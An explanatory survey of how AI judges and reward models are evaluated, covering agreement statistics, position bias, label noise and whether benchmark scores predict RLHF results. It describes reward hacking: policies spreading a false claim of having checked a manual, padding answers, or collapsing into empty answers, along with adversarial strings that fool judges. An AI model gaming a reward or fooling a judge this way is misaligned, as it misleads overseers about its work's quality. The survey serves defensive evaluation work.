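A judge that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly consistent when it sees the same pair again in the same order. But swapping the answers changes the winner of every pair, and if the better answer comes first half the time, the judge is right half the time. A judge that always picks the longer answer is just as consistent, and swapping never changes its choice, but it is valid only to the extent that longer answers are better.

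| Measure | Formula | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | pairs of runs with the same verdict / all pairs of runs | Consistency |
| Raw agreement | verdicts that match the reference label / all verdicts | Validity |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | Validity, corrected for chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ | Agreement among any number of raters or runs, corrected for chance |
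| False positive rate | bad answers accepted / all bad answers | Validity on bad answers |
| False negative rate | good answers rejected / all good answers | Validity on good answers |
| Flip rate | pairs whose winner changes when the answers swap places / all pairs | Freedom from position bias |

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Dₒ and Dₑ are the observed and expected disagreement.

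### Repeatable but wrong

Repeat agreement is the easiest of these to measure because it needs no labels. It depends heavily on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges' scores varied so much between runs that in the worst case they were almost arbitrary.

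High repeat agreement is weak evidence of validity. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively, with the average of nine human raters. The raters agreed closely with one another (average correlation 0.97), so human disagreement can't explain the low correlations.

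LLaMA-3-8B also scored answers 23 points too high on average. If it overrated every answer to a prompt equally, the excess would cancel in training. The low correlation is more worrying because it suggests the judge often ranked answers in the wrong order. Both judges are old, and a very small model wrote the answers, so the exact figures may not apply to newer systems.

### How 85% agreement can mean almost nothing

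Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it can be high for a judge that hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Suppose a human marks 180 of 200 answers as good, and the judge also accepts 180 but picks them at random. The two will still agree on 164 answers on average, or 82%.

| Human label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 165 | 15 |
| Bad | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. But two raters who each accept 90% of answers at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judge achieves:

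(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

A judge that accepted everything would have higher raw agreement, 90%, but a kappa of 0. The judge in this example rejects only 8% of good answers but accepts 75% of bad ones, so its Youden's J is 0.17, the same as its kappa. The two are equal here because the human and the judge accept the same number of answers.

Cohen's kappa and Youden's J generally differ, because kappa depends on the share of answers that are good. A judge that makes mistakes on 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones has a J of 0.80 regardless of that share. Its kappa is 0.80 if half the answers are good, 0.59 if 90% are good and 0.24 if 98% are good. As a policy improves in training, more of its answers are good, so a judge's kappa can fall even if its error rates stay the same. The two error rates are also worth reporting separately, because a single figure doesn't show whether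 the judge is too lenient or too strict.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but works from disagreement. In the example, the human and the judge disagree on 15% of answers. Two verdicts drawn at random from all 400 would disagree 18% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.18 = 0.17. Alpha has the advantage of handling more than two raters, missing ratings and rating scales. The usual version for numerical scores squares the distance between ratings, so on a five-point scale a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

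When judges compare two answers, developers can avoid this problem by putting the better answer first in half the pairs. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. If the better answer always comes first, kappa is 0 for every judge, even a perfect one, because always choosing the first answer would match every label.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for current practice. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 AI judges from nine providers on JudgeBench, RewardBench and MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons labelled by experts. The gap in the table is raw agreement minus kappa, in percentage points.

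| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 |

On MT-Bench, the gap between percent agreement and kappa was between 34 and 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts, so chance agreement is about one third, and a judge with 85% agreement should have a kappa of about 0.78, but Norman and colleagues report about 0.48.

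The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Many of these judges may be fairly good at picking the better answer but poor at recognising when neither is better. The other two benchmarks have no ties, and chance accounts for nearly all of the gap there. If the two labels were equally common, chance would produce an average gap of about 21 points on JudgeBench and 9 on RewardBench.

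The judges' rankings also changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on every benchmark. Some of this movement is noise, because judges with adjacent ranks on MT-Bench differed by less than a point of kappa on average. But the benchmarks also measure different things, since MT-Bench labels record which answer experts preferred and JudgeBench labels record which answer is correct.

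### Stable verdicts that depend on order

Norman's team also repeated each judgment three to five times at temperature 0 and showed every pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges, with an alpha of 0.992 across repeated runs on MT-Bench. Yet swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest repeat agreement, at 0.988, and swapping changed its verdict on 12% of MT-Bench pairs and 22% of JudgeBench pairs. Measuring only repeat agreement would have missed this sensitivity to answer order.

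| Judge | Repeat agreement (alpha), MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

A high flip rate can come from a preference for one position or from low repeatability. MiniMax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench, but it was much less repeatable, so some of its verdicts would have changed without a swap. To separate the two causes, researchers calculate *position bias*, the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer when the judge sees each pair in both orders. MiniMax M2.7's position bias was only 0.02, which suggests its flips went in both directions about equally.

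Qwen 3 8B's position bias was 0.192. This figure is hard to interpret because a judge that always picks a winner can't have a position bias greater than half its flip rate. If such a judge flips on 20% of pairs and always favors the first answer when it does, the first answer wins 60% of the time, a bias of 0.10. Tied verdicts may have inflated the published value, but the flip rates are enough to show the problem.

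Measured length bias depends even more on the choice of statistic. Norman and colleagues correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers, and found a correlation below 0.011 for every judge and 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7. Yet M2.7 was one of the MiniMax models with a length bias of about 13% in the filler test by Yang and colleagues. Both results can be true, because a correlation across ordinary answers mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything else that differs between long and short answers.

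Norman's team switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where it could, so the same models might do better with reasoning on.

### What item response theory adds

All these statistics depend on both the judge and the set of answers. If a judge's agreement is low, the judge may be unreliable, or the answers may be nearly equal in quality. *Item response theory*, which test designers use to separate students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions, can help distinguish these causes.

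Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges that rate answers on a scale. Their model gives the probability that an answer of quality θ gets a score of at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. The *discrimination* α (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) determines how sharply the probability rises around that point. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 1, an answer of quality 2 has an 88% chance of scoring at least 4 when α is 2, but only a 62% chance when α is 0.5.

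A lenient judge has low thresholds, and a vague one has low discrimination. Both may disagree with a human equally often, but a developer can correct leniency by adjusting the scale, provided the judge still gives different scores to good and bad answers. Rescaling can't restore distinctions that a vague judge doesn't make.

Choi and colleagues ran seven judges with an original prompt and three slightly altered versions, which contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They let α and β vary between versions but gave each answer a single θ. From the fitted model they calculated two measures:

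- **Prompt consistency** is the relative variation, across the four versions, in how widely quality varies among answers with the same score. Lower is better, and the researchers accept values up to 0.10.
- **Marginal reliability** is the variance of the estimated qualities, divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. At 0.7, the lowest value they regard as acceptable, 30% of the variation is measurement error.

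No judge met both standards on every criterion. The measures also revealed different problems. Judges could only mark yes or no for whether a reply in a conversation was understandable, and every judge's marginal reliability on that criterion was between 0.34 and 0.53. On three other conversation criteria, replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one generally raised marginal reliability to 0.90 or more, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further. More detailed instructions mostly improved prompt consistency instead.

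A judge can have high marginal reliability and still be invalid, because the model estimates quality from the judge's own scores. If a judge rates answers by length, θ will measure length, perhaps very precisely. Something like this may have happened with judges of generated images. Their marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores barely correlated with human ratings.

### Labels that are themselves wrong

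To test validity, a developer needs reference labels, and these contain mistakes too. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge agrees with only 80% of them. For accept-or-reject verdicts, if the judge's mistakes are independent of the labels' mistakes, then

measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

where a is the judge's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. A judge that is right 90% of the time scores 74% against labels that are 20% wrong. A developer who knows e can work backwards: (0.74 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.90.

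This correction fails if the judge and the labelers make the same mistakes. If 80% of the labels are correct, a judge that reproduced every label would show 100% agreement, 20 points more than a perfect judge, despite being right only 80% of the time. The judge and the labelers can easily make the same mistakes when a language model wrote the reference labels, or when human labelers and the judge both favour confident answers.

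One way to allow for imperfect labels is to test humans the same way as judges. Yang and colleagues left out one annotator at a time and compared both that annotator and the judges with the remaining annotators. On PandaLM, a set of comparisons between answers, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 and humans had 0.92. On a set of ratings of technical answers, the best judge had 0.62 and humans had 0.56. The best judge did at least as well as humans only on the technical answers, even though its kappa was lower there.

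### Can the judge replace a rater?

The *alternative annotator test* turns this comparison into a decision. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 answers. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each answer, compare how well that annotator and the AI judge each match the others.
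2. Count the answers on which the judge matches at least as well as the annotator, and those on which the annotator matches at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether the judge's share is greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of the judge. The allowance is 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts.
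4. Repeat for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance means a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it would replace. If an expert does at least as well as the judge on 85% of answers, and the judge does at least as well as the expert on 75%, the judge can still win if there are enough answers to show that the real difference is less than 20 points.

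Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On most datasets, at least one model passed with a simple prompt, but none passed on MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference training, even with the largest allowance.

The test requires the same people to label all the answers, which rarely happens when a large crowd supplies preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of answers with three human labels each, replaces one label per answer with the AI judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha with the judge's labels included must be reliably above 0.56.

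The researchers ran 18 models on 20 datasets, using only the models suited to each type of data. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, 35% of the pairings of model and dataset passed the test, and with the best prompt for each pairing, 47% did. One dataset of pictures had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

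Passing the test means little if the humans barely agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their preference datasets fall below that threshold. Human alpha was 0.28 for comparisons of written answers, but 0.12 for generated images and 0.01 for synthetic speech.

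The test also can't detect mistakes that humans and the judge share. Because it compares the judge with a typical annotator, a judge that follows the majority's taste can pass even if it ignores a minority's taste.

### When more than one verdict is right

The methods so far assume that each rater has one verdict in mind. Sometimes a rater finds two verdicts reasonable, often because the instructions are vague. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. Unlike disagreement between raters, it can arise within a single person.

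Suppose a human and a judge label 100 answers as toxic or harmless. They agree on 70, and both consider either label reasonable for the other 30. If they have to choose one, the human may call all 30 harmless and the judge may call them all toxic. Their measured agreement is then 70%, although they assess every answer the same way. A judge that is certain all 30 are harmless would instead show 100% agreement with this human, despite assessing those 30 differently.

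Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which verdicts a rater finds reasonable unless the instructions say how to handle doubtful cases. They recommend asking raters to mark every verdict that could reasonably apply, then comparing how often the human and the judge mark each verdict.

Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, the judge chosen by standard agreement performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allows for several reasonable verdicts. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh at detecting toxicity when the researchers used forced-choice ratings. With the other method, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions matched people's 30% less well than Mistral Small's did.

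These figures depend on assumptions about which other verdicts people would have accepted, because the human datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers simulated a range of possibilities, and the loss from standard agreement was larger when they assumed more indeterminacy. The result shows that the problem could be serious, but not how serious it is in any particular dataset.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option for single answers, or a "tie" option for comparisons, and tell raters when to use it. A developer who already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating on 100 answers, which recovered most of the benefit in the simulations.

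### How many answers to check

The number of labelled answers a developer needs depends on the statistic. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a false positive rate of about 5% with a margin of error of 2 percentage points requires about 456 answers known to be bad, because good answers carry no information about false positives. If 20% of the policy's answers are bad, the developer has to label about 2,280 answers to find that many bad ones, and if only 10% are bad, about 4,560. Estimating the false negative rate requires a separate sample of good answers.

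A sample of 100 answers, which is often enough for the alternative annotator test, is far too small to estimate a judge's false positive rate precisely. If the sample contains 20 bad answers and the judge accepts one, the estimated rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 24%. Finding no false positives in a small sample is also weak evidence that the rate is low. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 bad answers, all of which the judge rejects.

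Yang and colleagues report intervals that indicate how precisely a judge's overall accuracy can be measured. With 200 answers, an accuracy of 68% had a 95% interval from 61% to 74%. With 1,997 comparisons, an accuracy of 74% had an interval from 72% to 76%. Differences between judges can easily be smaller than the width of these intervals. When Yang and colleagues compared each judge with the next larger or newer one on the same examples, only 2 of 18 differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Both came from replacing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B.

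Asking the judge again doesn't make up for a shortage of labelled answers. On one test set, Qwen3 judges' mistakes were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 across repeated calls, and a five-vote majority raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Several answers to the same prompt also give less information than the same number of answers to different prompts, because a judge that misunderstands a prompt may misjudge every answer to it. If a developer collects 456 bad answers, eight for each of 57 prompts, and the judge's mistakes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the sample is only as informative as about 147 independent answers, and the margin of error grows from 2 points to about 3.5.

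## Which checks before training predict how training will go?

Training a policy is expensive, so developers usually choose a judge by first testing it on labelled answers. The test helps only if judges that score higher on it also produce better policies. Checking this requires training a policy with each of many judges, and few research teams have done so. Their results suggest that tests can identify very bad judges but often fail to rank the decent ones.

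### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and checked it against people's opinions of trained models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine popular reward models scored them all. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the winner, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the loser. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the trained copies and three unmodified models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes.

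The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. On the site's scale, which works like chess ratings, a gap of 44 points means the better model wins about 56% of votes. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement over the untrained Llama, which scored 1178. Size was a poor predictor, as a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the InternLM2 family led to a score of 1204 and the 20-billion-parameter version led to 1173.

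PPE has two parts. One contains 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 models, and the other contains 2,555 questions with checkable answers, each answered 32 times. The share of human votes that a reward model matched was the best predictor of the final scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. How well a reward model ranked the 20 models overall had almost no correlation with the final scores. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

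With nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues compared 49 combinations of measure and prompt category on the human votes alone, and the highest of many correlations tends to be an overestimate. The benchmark's votes and the final votes both came from Chatbot Arena users, which probably also raised the correlation. DPO gave the policies no chance to write new answers that exploited the reward model, and the researchers warn that PPO may need different measures.

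### High scores, poor policies

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, against PPO as well as best-of-n selection. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five areas, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four. The sixth has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the score gaps between right and wrong answers are larger than those among right answers.

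In a test of best-of-n selection, 113 reward models each picked one of 16 answers that Tülu 3 8B gave to each question in seven tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores made better selections in mathematics and code.

The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests.

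| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tülu, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

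The reward models built on Llama had the highest scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16 selection, yet they barely improved the policy. Other benchmarks, including PPE, also placed them at or near the top. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three that the researchers made bad on purpose.

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Tülu and Llama Instruct share a base model but were trained differently afterwards. The researchers advise developers to train a reward model from their own model, using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the high-scoring one. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each PPO run, so its scores would not show a decline late in training.

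### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Two judges with nearly equal benchmark scores can also have opposite effects on training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with each of two AI judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

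The judges differed in the reasons they gave. A judge can choose the better reply for the wrong reason, which Lai and colleagues call *spurious correctness*. For example, when a user is upset about a failed presentation, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's reasons matched it. On one benchmark, the reasons didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

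The share of pairs where a judge gave both the right verdict and the right reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' average performance, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. These figures come from a handful of judges. The paper lists final scores for six of them, not including RRM-32B. On those six, the correlations work out to 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy, so much of the reported gap seems to come from RRM-32B. Checking reasons exposed only one bad judge that accuracy had missed.

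Other recent work also gives only limited support for using benchmarks to predict training results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) predicted results better than two other personalised benchmarks, but its rank correlations were only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found RewardBench useful but not always predictive. In that study, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

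### Why fixed test sets mislead

A benchmark's answers usually come from models other than the policy, so a judge's errors on them may differ from its errors in training. Using the policy's own answers instead made little difference in the one direct test. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the truth and measured the other nine against it.

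Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results. When the test used the policy's own answers, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.65. The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the test paired very good answers with middling ones, which are the choices a judge faces as a policy improves. Using five answers per prompt instead of two also helped slightly. But all ten reward models started from the same language model and differed mainly in their flipped labels, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal errors specific to one policy's answers.

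Benchmarks also give errors equal weight even when their effects differ greatly, so a mistake on one unusual prompt counts as much as one that the policy could trigger on every prompt. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, adds that the right verdict often depends on the application and on the developer's own policies, such as which requests to refuse, and a general benchmark can't test for those.

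Finally, nothing in a fixed test set searches for the judge's mistakes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the problem with five possible answers:

| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

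On pairs of different answers drawn from this policy, the judge is right 94% of the time. Choosing the answer it ranks highest out of eight raises average quality from 0.31 to 0.68, but choosing from 100 lowers it to 0.29, and from 1,000 to 0.10. Every ranking mistake involves d or e, which together make up 4% of the answers, so the mistakes would barely affect an ordinary test score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly warns that comparing average scores misses disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which affect training most.

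### An audit of two judges

A developer can reduce these problems by testing the judge on the policy it will train. Suppose a company wants to train a model to answer questions about its software and has two candidate judges, one strict and one lenient. Both score answers from 0 to 100 and accept those that score at least 50. The results in this example are invented.

1. **Sample the policy's answers.** The developer takes 1,000 training prompts and has the starting policy write eight answers to each, using the same settings as in training.

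2. **Label a subset independently.** Experts who can't see the judges' scores label one answer per prompt, finding 400 good and 600 bad. Labelling several answers per prompt would add less information. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, which makes eight answers worth about 1.7 independent ones.

3. **Estimate both error rates.** The judges are equally accurate, but the strict one mostly rejects good answers and the lenient one mostly accepts bad ones. Brackets give 95% intervals.

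| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Good answers rejected | 100 of 400, or 25% (21.0–29.5%) | 30 of 400, or 7.5% (5.3–10.5%) |
| Bad answers accepted | 20 of 600, or 3.3% (2.2–5.1%) | 90 of 600, or 15% (12.4–18.1%) |
| Youden's J | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Share of accepted answers that are good | 94% | 80% |

   A developer who looked only at J would choose the lenient judge.

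4. **Look for properties that the false positives share.** Of the 90 bad answers that the lenient judge accepts, 54 contain a false claim to have checked the manual. This claim appears in 80 of the 1,000 labelled answers, 72 of them bad. The lenient judge accepts 75% of the bad answers that contain it and 7% of those that don't. The strict judge's 20 false positives have nothing obvious in common. Since a long search will always turn up some pattern by chance, the developer adds the claim to 200 bad answers that both judges had rejected. The lenient judge now accepts 120 of them, and the strict judge accepts 4.

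5. **Measure ties and reward spread.** The strict judge gives all eight answers the same score on 9% of prompts, and the lenient judge does so on 4%. The typical standard deviation within a group is 14 points for the strict judge and 19 for the lenient one. When either judge scores the same answer again, the score changes by about 3 points. Both judges therefore separate the policy's answers by much more than their own noise, and the lenient one separates them slightly better.

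6. **Select the best of n answers and grade them independently.** The policy writes 64 answers to each of 200 new prompts. Each judge picks the best of the first 4, the first 16 and all 64, and the experts label the picks.

| Answers to choose from | Good picks, strict judge | Good picks, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 60% | 62% |
| 16 | 69% | 60% |
| 64 | 74% | 49% |

   With four answers, the lenient judge looks slightly better. With 64, it often finds a bad answer that it overrates.

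7. **Run a short training pilot.** The developer trains for 100 steps with each judge. A second judge from another model family scores the results, and experts check a sample of its verdicts. The training reward rises in both runs. With the strict judge, the share of good answers grows from 40% to 53%. With the lenient judge, it reaches 50% at step 50 and then falls to 47%. The false claim about the manual has spread from 8% to 24% of answers, and the lenient judge now accepts 35% of bad answers. Even so, its J is still 0.58.

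8. **Fix a stopping rule before the full run.** Every 50 steps, the second judge will score 800 answers. Training will stop if the share of good answers is at least 5 points below its best level at two checks in a row, and the developer will keep the best checkpoint. A difference of 5 points is about twice the standard error at this sample size. Setting the rule in advance makes it harder to justify continuing just because the training reward is still rising.

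The developer chooses the strict judge, but could instead correct the lenient judge's tendency to favor false claims and retest that judge. Before the pilot, the audit needs up to 2,400 expert labels, 1,000 in the second step and 1,400 in the sixth.

### Which steps have predicted results

Looking for shared properties has the best experimental support, from the runs in which Egashira and colleagues rewarded planted phrases. The false claim in the example is fairly common and appears mostly in bad answers, and that combination led to collapse in some of those runs. But a developer has to find the trigger first, and it may be too rare to appear in 1,000 answers.

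*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested an audit of natural errors. Before training a small model on Python tasks, it measured how often each task's tests accepted wrong programs. Tasks whose tests accepted more wrong programs in the audit tended to give wrong programs more reward during training (rank correlation 0.80). But the audit did not predict how much this would harm the final model, since training with stricter tests made that model little better.

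The evidence that error rates predict how training will go is mixed. They predict the effect of random mistakes much better than the effect of systematic ones, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that accuracy before training predicts only the general direction training will take.

The main evidence for checking ties and reward spread is Razin and colleagues' finding about reward variance. They tested six reward models and did not use GRPO for training.

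A good best-of-n result can be falsely reassuring. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, the reward models that picked the best answers were among the worst for PPO. A fall in quality as n grows is more useful, because it shows that the judge gives some of its highest scores to bad answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a related warning sign, based on how well a judge's scores match real quality among its top-ranked answers. Neither check can detect a way of exploiting the judge that the policy learns only during training.

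A short pilot run can catch a failure that starts early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions was already getting worse by step 45 of 476. Since step 15, its training reward had risen from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions had fallen from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 points.

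Other failures start too late for a short pilot to catch. The decline under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge began only after step 200, and policies took more than 450 steps to exploit the self-praise bias that Wang and colleagues planted. The choice of second judge also matters. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that if human approval is used both to train and to evaluate a policy, the training and the evaluation will tend to fail together. The same applies to two AI judges with similar weaknesses.

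The case for a stopping rule rests mostly on reasoning. Stopping near the peak in real quality should help in runs like those of Gao and colleagues, where quality eventually fell, but even a perfect rule would have improved the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues only a little.

### The survey's reporting protocol

Gupta and Joshi propose a similar set of measurements for researchers to report. Under their protocol, researchers report both error rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. They also describe the structure of the errors, audit the reference labels and report a trusted score beside the training reward. Each item comes from a finding in the survey, but Gupta and Joshi did not test whether following the whole protocol leads to better choices.

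The protocol is meant to make published experiments comparable, so many of its items are available only after training, including the final and best checkpoints, success over several attempts and variation between runs. Other items help show whether the judge caused an improvement. These include training with random rewards for comparison, using more than one model family and testing on problems newer than the model. The protocol doesn't include reward spread, best-of-n selection, a pilot or a stopping rule.

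It does include one check missing from the audit above, which is deliberately attacking the judge with inputs such as empty answers or single symbols. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such attacks made Llama-3-70B accept 80.6% of bad answers on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

Another study in the survey connects these attacks to training. Five of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, when the judge returned only accept or reject. The researchers searched for short strings that fooled the judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. Repeating the runs with the fine-tuned judge prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets and cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time.
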